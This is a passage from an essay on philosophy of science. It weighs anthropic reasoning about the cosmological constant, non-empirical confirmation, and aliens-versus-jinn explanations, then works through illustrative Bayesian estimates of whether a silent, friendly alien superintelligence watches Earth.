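maximum vacuum energy density ≈ (1 + 5)³ × present matter density = 216 × present matter density

Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varies at random between universes, ours should be below this limit but has no reason to be at or extremely near zero. This prediction could have failed, and at first it seemed to, because counts of distant galaxies suggested a constant too small for his explanation. He wrote in *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant* that if the counts ruled out larger values, we could conclude that his reasoning didn't explain why the constant is small. Eleven years later, observations of exploding stars showed that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The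 energy of empty space turned out to be a little over twice the density of matter, or about a hundredth of the limit.

Weinberg and his colleagues also estimated that the chance of a value as low as ours was between 5 and 12 per cent. They assumed that we are typical observers and that the number of observers in a universe is proportional to the share of its matter that ends up in galaxies.

Smolin's first objection is that the upper limit doesn't depend on life or other universes. We know that galaxies exist, so we could work out the limit even if ours were the only universe. If astronomers had measured a constant above the limit, they would have questioned their theory of how galaxies form, not the multiverse. He is right about the upper limit, but it gives no reason to expect a value other than zero, and Weinberg needed the multiverse for that.

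The second objection is more damaging. Weinberg varied only the cosmological constant. If the size of the ripples in the early universe also varies, galaxies can form in universes with much larger constants, and the chance of a value as low as ours falls to about 1 in 10,000. The table shows how much this matters. Its numbers are invented, except for the 10 per cent, which is within Weinberg's range. It leaves out pure chance as an explanation, which few physicists took seriously.

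| Explanation for the small constant | Probability before 1998 | Chance of a value this low, but not zero | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown law makes it exactly zero | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| An unknown law makes it small | 20% | 5% | 33% |
| It varies across a multiverse | 20% | 10% | 67% |

If the chance of observing a cosmological constant as small as ours in a multiverse is 1 in 10,000 rather than 10 per cent, the probability of the multiverse falls from 20 to 0.2 per cent instead of rising to 67 per cent. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018) used computer simulations of galaxies and put this chance at 2 per cent for one way of weighting the universes, but the answer changes a lot with the weighting. In *The cosmological constant problems* (2001), Weinberg thought the method would probably apply only to this constant.

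Later work also shows how flexible such explanations can be. Results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, hint that the energy driving the expansion changes over time. *Why w ≠ −1?* (2025) shows that selection by observers could also produce this change, if a very light particle supplies some of the energy. That may be true, but it explains the DESI results after the fact rather than predicting them.

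Weinberg could derive a number by reasoning about unobservable universes because he had a well-tested theory of how galaxies form. We have no comparable theory of what superintelligences do. The grabby aliens model is the closest attempt, but it was fitted to the main evidence it explains.

### Support from outside the theory

Some physicists trust string theory even though no experiment has confirmed it. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, thinks they could have good reasons. By confirmation he means only that something raises a theory's probability. He describes three arguments that can do this:

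- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the problem, without success.
- **Track record.** Similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests.
- **Unexpected connections.** A theory designed to solve one problem turns out to solve others too.

Each is evidence that few rival theories are possible. If so, the one we have is more likely to be right.

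None of the three arguments is strong by itself. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that no good alternative exists, and a 30 per cent chance that scientists would have missed any alternatives that do. Failing to find one then raises the probability that none exists to 45 per cent. If scientists would have missed them 90 per cent of the time, it rises only to 22 per cent. A good track record suggests that scientists in the field don't often miss alternatives, which is why Dawid wants the arguments used together. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass. Almost all physicists trusted it long before they found the Higgs boson in 2012.

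Carlo Rovelli objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory has no alternatives under the right assumptions, which may be false. He adds that string theory does have alternatives. Dawid accepts that arguments of this kind have never settled a question in any science. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), he has also defended the prior probabilities his argument requires, saying they are plausible in a successful field of research.

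Hidden superintelligence does badly on all three of Dawid's arguments. The silence has many other possible explanations, including the simple one that nobody is there. The search for alien technology hasn't succeeded yet, and earlier claims about aliens, such as the canals on Mars, have a poor record. Hidden superintelligence hasn't unexpectedly solved any other problem. Dawid also limits his method to theories that will make predictions once we understand them well enough, which excludes any superintelligence defined as undetectable.

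### Aliens against jinn

In *Aliens of the Gaps?*, Sheikh (2025) uses a list of explanatory virtues to score how well the alien hypothesis explains UFO sightings, abduction reports and similar events. He assumes that no good scientific explanation is available. He also takes the aliens to be living organisms, so the scores might differ for machines.

He counts four points in favour of aliens as an explanation. They would make the reports likely, they could explain many other things, the laws of physics allow them, and they fit a picture in which life develops on many planets. But they also raise new questions, such as why an advanced civilisation would need to kidnap people to study them. People who favour this explanation also have to invent special abilities, such as cloaking, to explain why the craft disappear.

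Sheikh then compares aliens with jinn, the free and sometimes deceitful spirits of Islamic theology. He judges jinn the better explanation on scope, depth, epistemic probability and not being ad hoc, and aliens the better one on physical possibility, simplicity and fit with the rest of nature. He concludes that, other things being equal, we should prefer jinn.

Sheikh's point about ad hoc explanations is partly right. Islamic theology said that jinn can change shape long before anybody reported a flying saucer, so nobody invented this ability to explain one. But a being that can take any form and wants to deceive us could account for any report. Sheikh counts this breadth as a strength, but Kipping and Wright warn against explanations that, like this one, can account for anything. The jinn and alien explanations are both very easy to vary, which makes them bad explanations by Deutsch's standard.

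He also sets aside the ability to make predictions, which he thinks explanations in terms of a free agent don't need. This removes the virtue most likely to distinguish the candidates. He gives jinn the higher epistemic probability because more worldviews entail that they exist, but the number of such worldviews doesn't measure how likely any of them is to be true. Human error and human technology do poorly in his comparison, although they are the only candidates that we know exist.

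### Rivals that agree only for now

Two hypotheses that fit all the evidence today may not both fit the evidence we find later. *The Rest is Silence* (Nielsen, 2025) compares a universe full of life with one in which only the Earth has any. The two are empirically equivalent at present, meaning that no observation we can make now favours one over the other, but they make different predictions about places we haven't examined.

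Nielsen imagines centuries of exploration in which we find no life on Mars or Titan, in the oceans under the ice of Europa and Enceladus, and then around other stars. Each failure makes a sterile universe more probable. Life on one of these worlds would be evidence against it, though much weaker evidence if that life shared an ancestor with ours. The result could also be stranger than either hypothesis suggests, for example if our Solar System were full of life and everywhere else were dead.

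When competing claims fit all present evidence, we should ask whether a better instrument could ever tell them apart. We could tell a Galaxy with quiet probes from an empty one by searching enough rocks, but no instrument could reveal whether a perfectly undetectable superintelligence exists.

### A procedure

These answers are compatible enough to combine into five steps:

1. **Fix the claim in advance**, and write down what would count against it, as Popper and Ellis and Silk ask.
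2. **List the auxiliary assumptions** and look for evidence for each one that doesn't come from the observation to be explained, following Sober's rule.
3. **Name the rivals.** Deutsch's test helps here: change one detail of the claim and see whether it explains things any less well.
4. **Price each escape clause** at the share of the original probability that belonged to versions containing it. If a clause also says where to look next, it may be worth the price, as Neptune was.
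5. **Separate belief from usefulness.** Dawid notes that physicists can have good reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with whether it is true.

### A friendly watcher that never intervenes

One version of the claim is that a friendly superintelligence is watching the Earth but has chosen not to interfere. To make this specific, suppose that another civilisation built the system, that it has kept instruments in the Solar System for at least 10,000 years, and that it will never affect anything that happens here. That rules out jamming telescopes, so it can hide its instruments only by making them small, dark or distant. A search that finds no instruments would count against this version. One verified intervention would refute it, although it might also be the best evidence so far for a different kind of superintelligence.

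The next table lists what the claim needs. The probabilities are illustrations, and each assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Assumption | Support that doesn't come from the silence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence can be built | Progress in AI, and no known physical obstacle | 80% |
| Another civilisation built one that could have reached us | Disputed estimates of how often intelligence evolves | 30% |
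| It has kept instruments here | Calculations suggesting that small probes are feasible | 50% |
| It is friendly | Almost none | 30% |
| It watches us and never intervenes | Weak comparisons with human restraint | 5% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.18 per cent.

The figure in the last row is low because the claim's two main parts conflict. A friendly system would care about our welfare, yet this one would have let smallpox kill roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Supporters might compare it to governments that keep outsiders away from isolated peoples. But one reason for that policy is that visitors bring diseases, and a superintelligence could presumably cure a disease without anyone noticing. Reasons we can't understand might lead it to hold back, but they might equally lead it to intervene, so this possibility doesn't justify a higher figure.

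The claim also has several rivals. To compare them, assume that 20 per cent of unfriendly systems here would have no interest in us and never intervene, and that the rest would act openly. Assume too that a friendly system that intervened would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice, and that any hidden instruments would have had a 90 per cent chance of escaping our searches so far.

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance that we would have noticed nothing | Probability now |
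|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence is here | 88% | 100% | 97.8% |
| A friendly one is here and never intervenes | 0.18% | 90% | 0.18% |
| A friendly one is here and intervenes | 3.42% | 9% | 0.34% |
| An indifferent one is here and never intervenes | 1.68% | 90% | 1.68% |
| An unfriendly one is openly at work | 6.72% | 0 | 0 |

The evidence barely changes the probability of the claim. Someone who thinks friendly systems are much more restrained could raise the 5 per cent to 50, but the claim's probability would still be below 2 per cent.

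The fourth row, an indifferent watcher, is a bigger problem for anyone who finds the claim comforting. An indifferent watcher explains everything that a friendly one does, and it would need no special reason to ignore smallpox. With these numbers, it is about nine times as probable as a friendly one. So even if we learned that a silent superintelligence was here, we would have little reason to think it cared about us.

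Suppose astronomers search the Moon and the co-orbital objects, with a 50 per cent chance of finding any instruments that are there, and find none. The claim's probability falls from 0.18 per cent to about 0.09. A supporter might reply that the instruments are as small as grains of dust. If a tenth of the original claim's probability belonged to instruments that small, the revised claim has a probability of about 0.02 per cent, not the original 0.18. Another supporter might say that the watcher secretly prevented a nuclear war. That removes the word "never" from the claim and moves it to the third row, where the supporter would have to explain why the watcher stopped the war but not smallpox.

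Looking for instruments could still be worthwhile. The search would test all three hypotheses in which hidden instruments are here. Together these have a probability of 2.2 per cent, about 12 times that of the friendly watcher alone. Much of the work would use images of the Moon that space agencies have already taken. But finding an instrument wouldn't show whether its owner was friendly.

Believing in the watcher gives us no practical reason to act differently. By definition it will never help, so a government certain that it exists should spend the same amount on preventing pandemics as one that has never heard of it.
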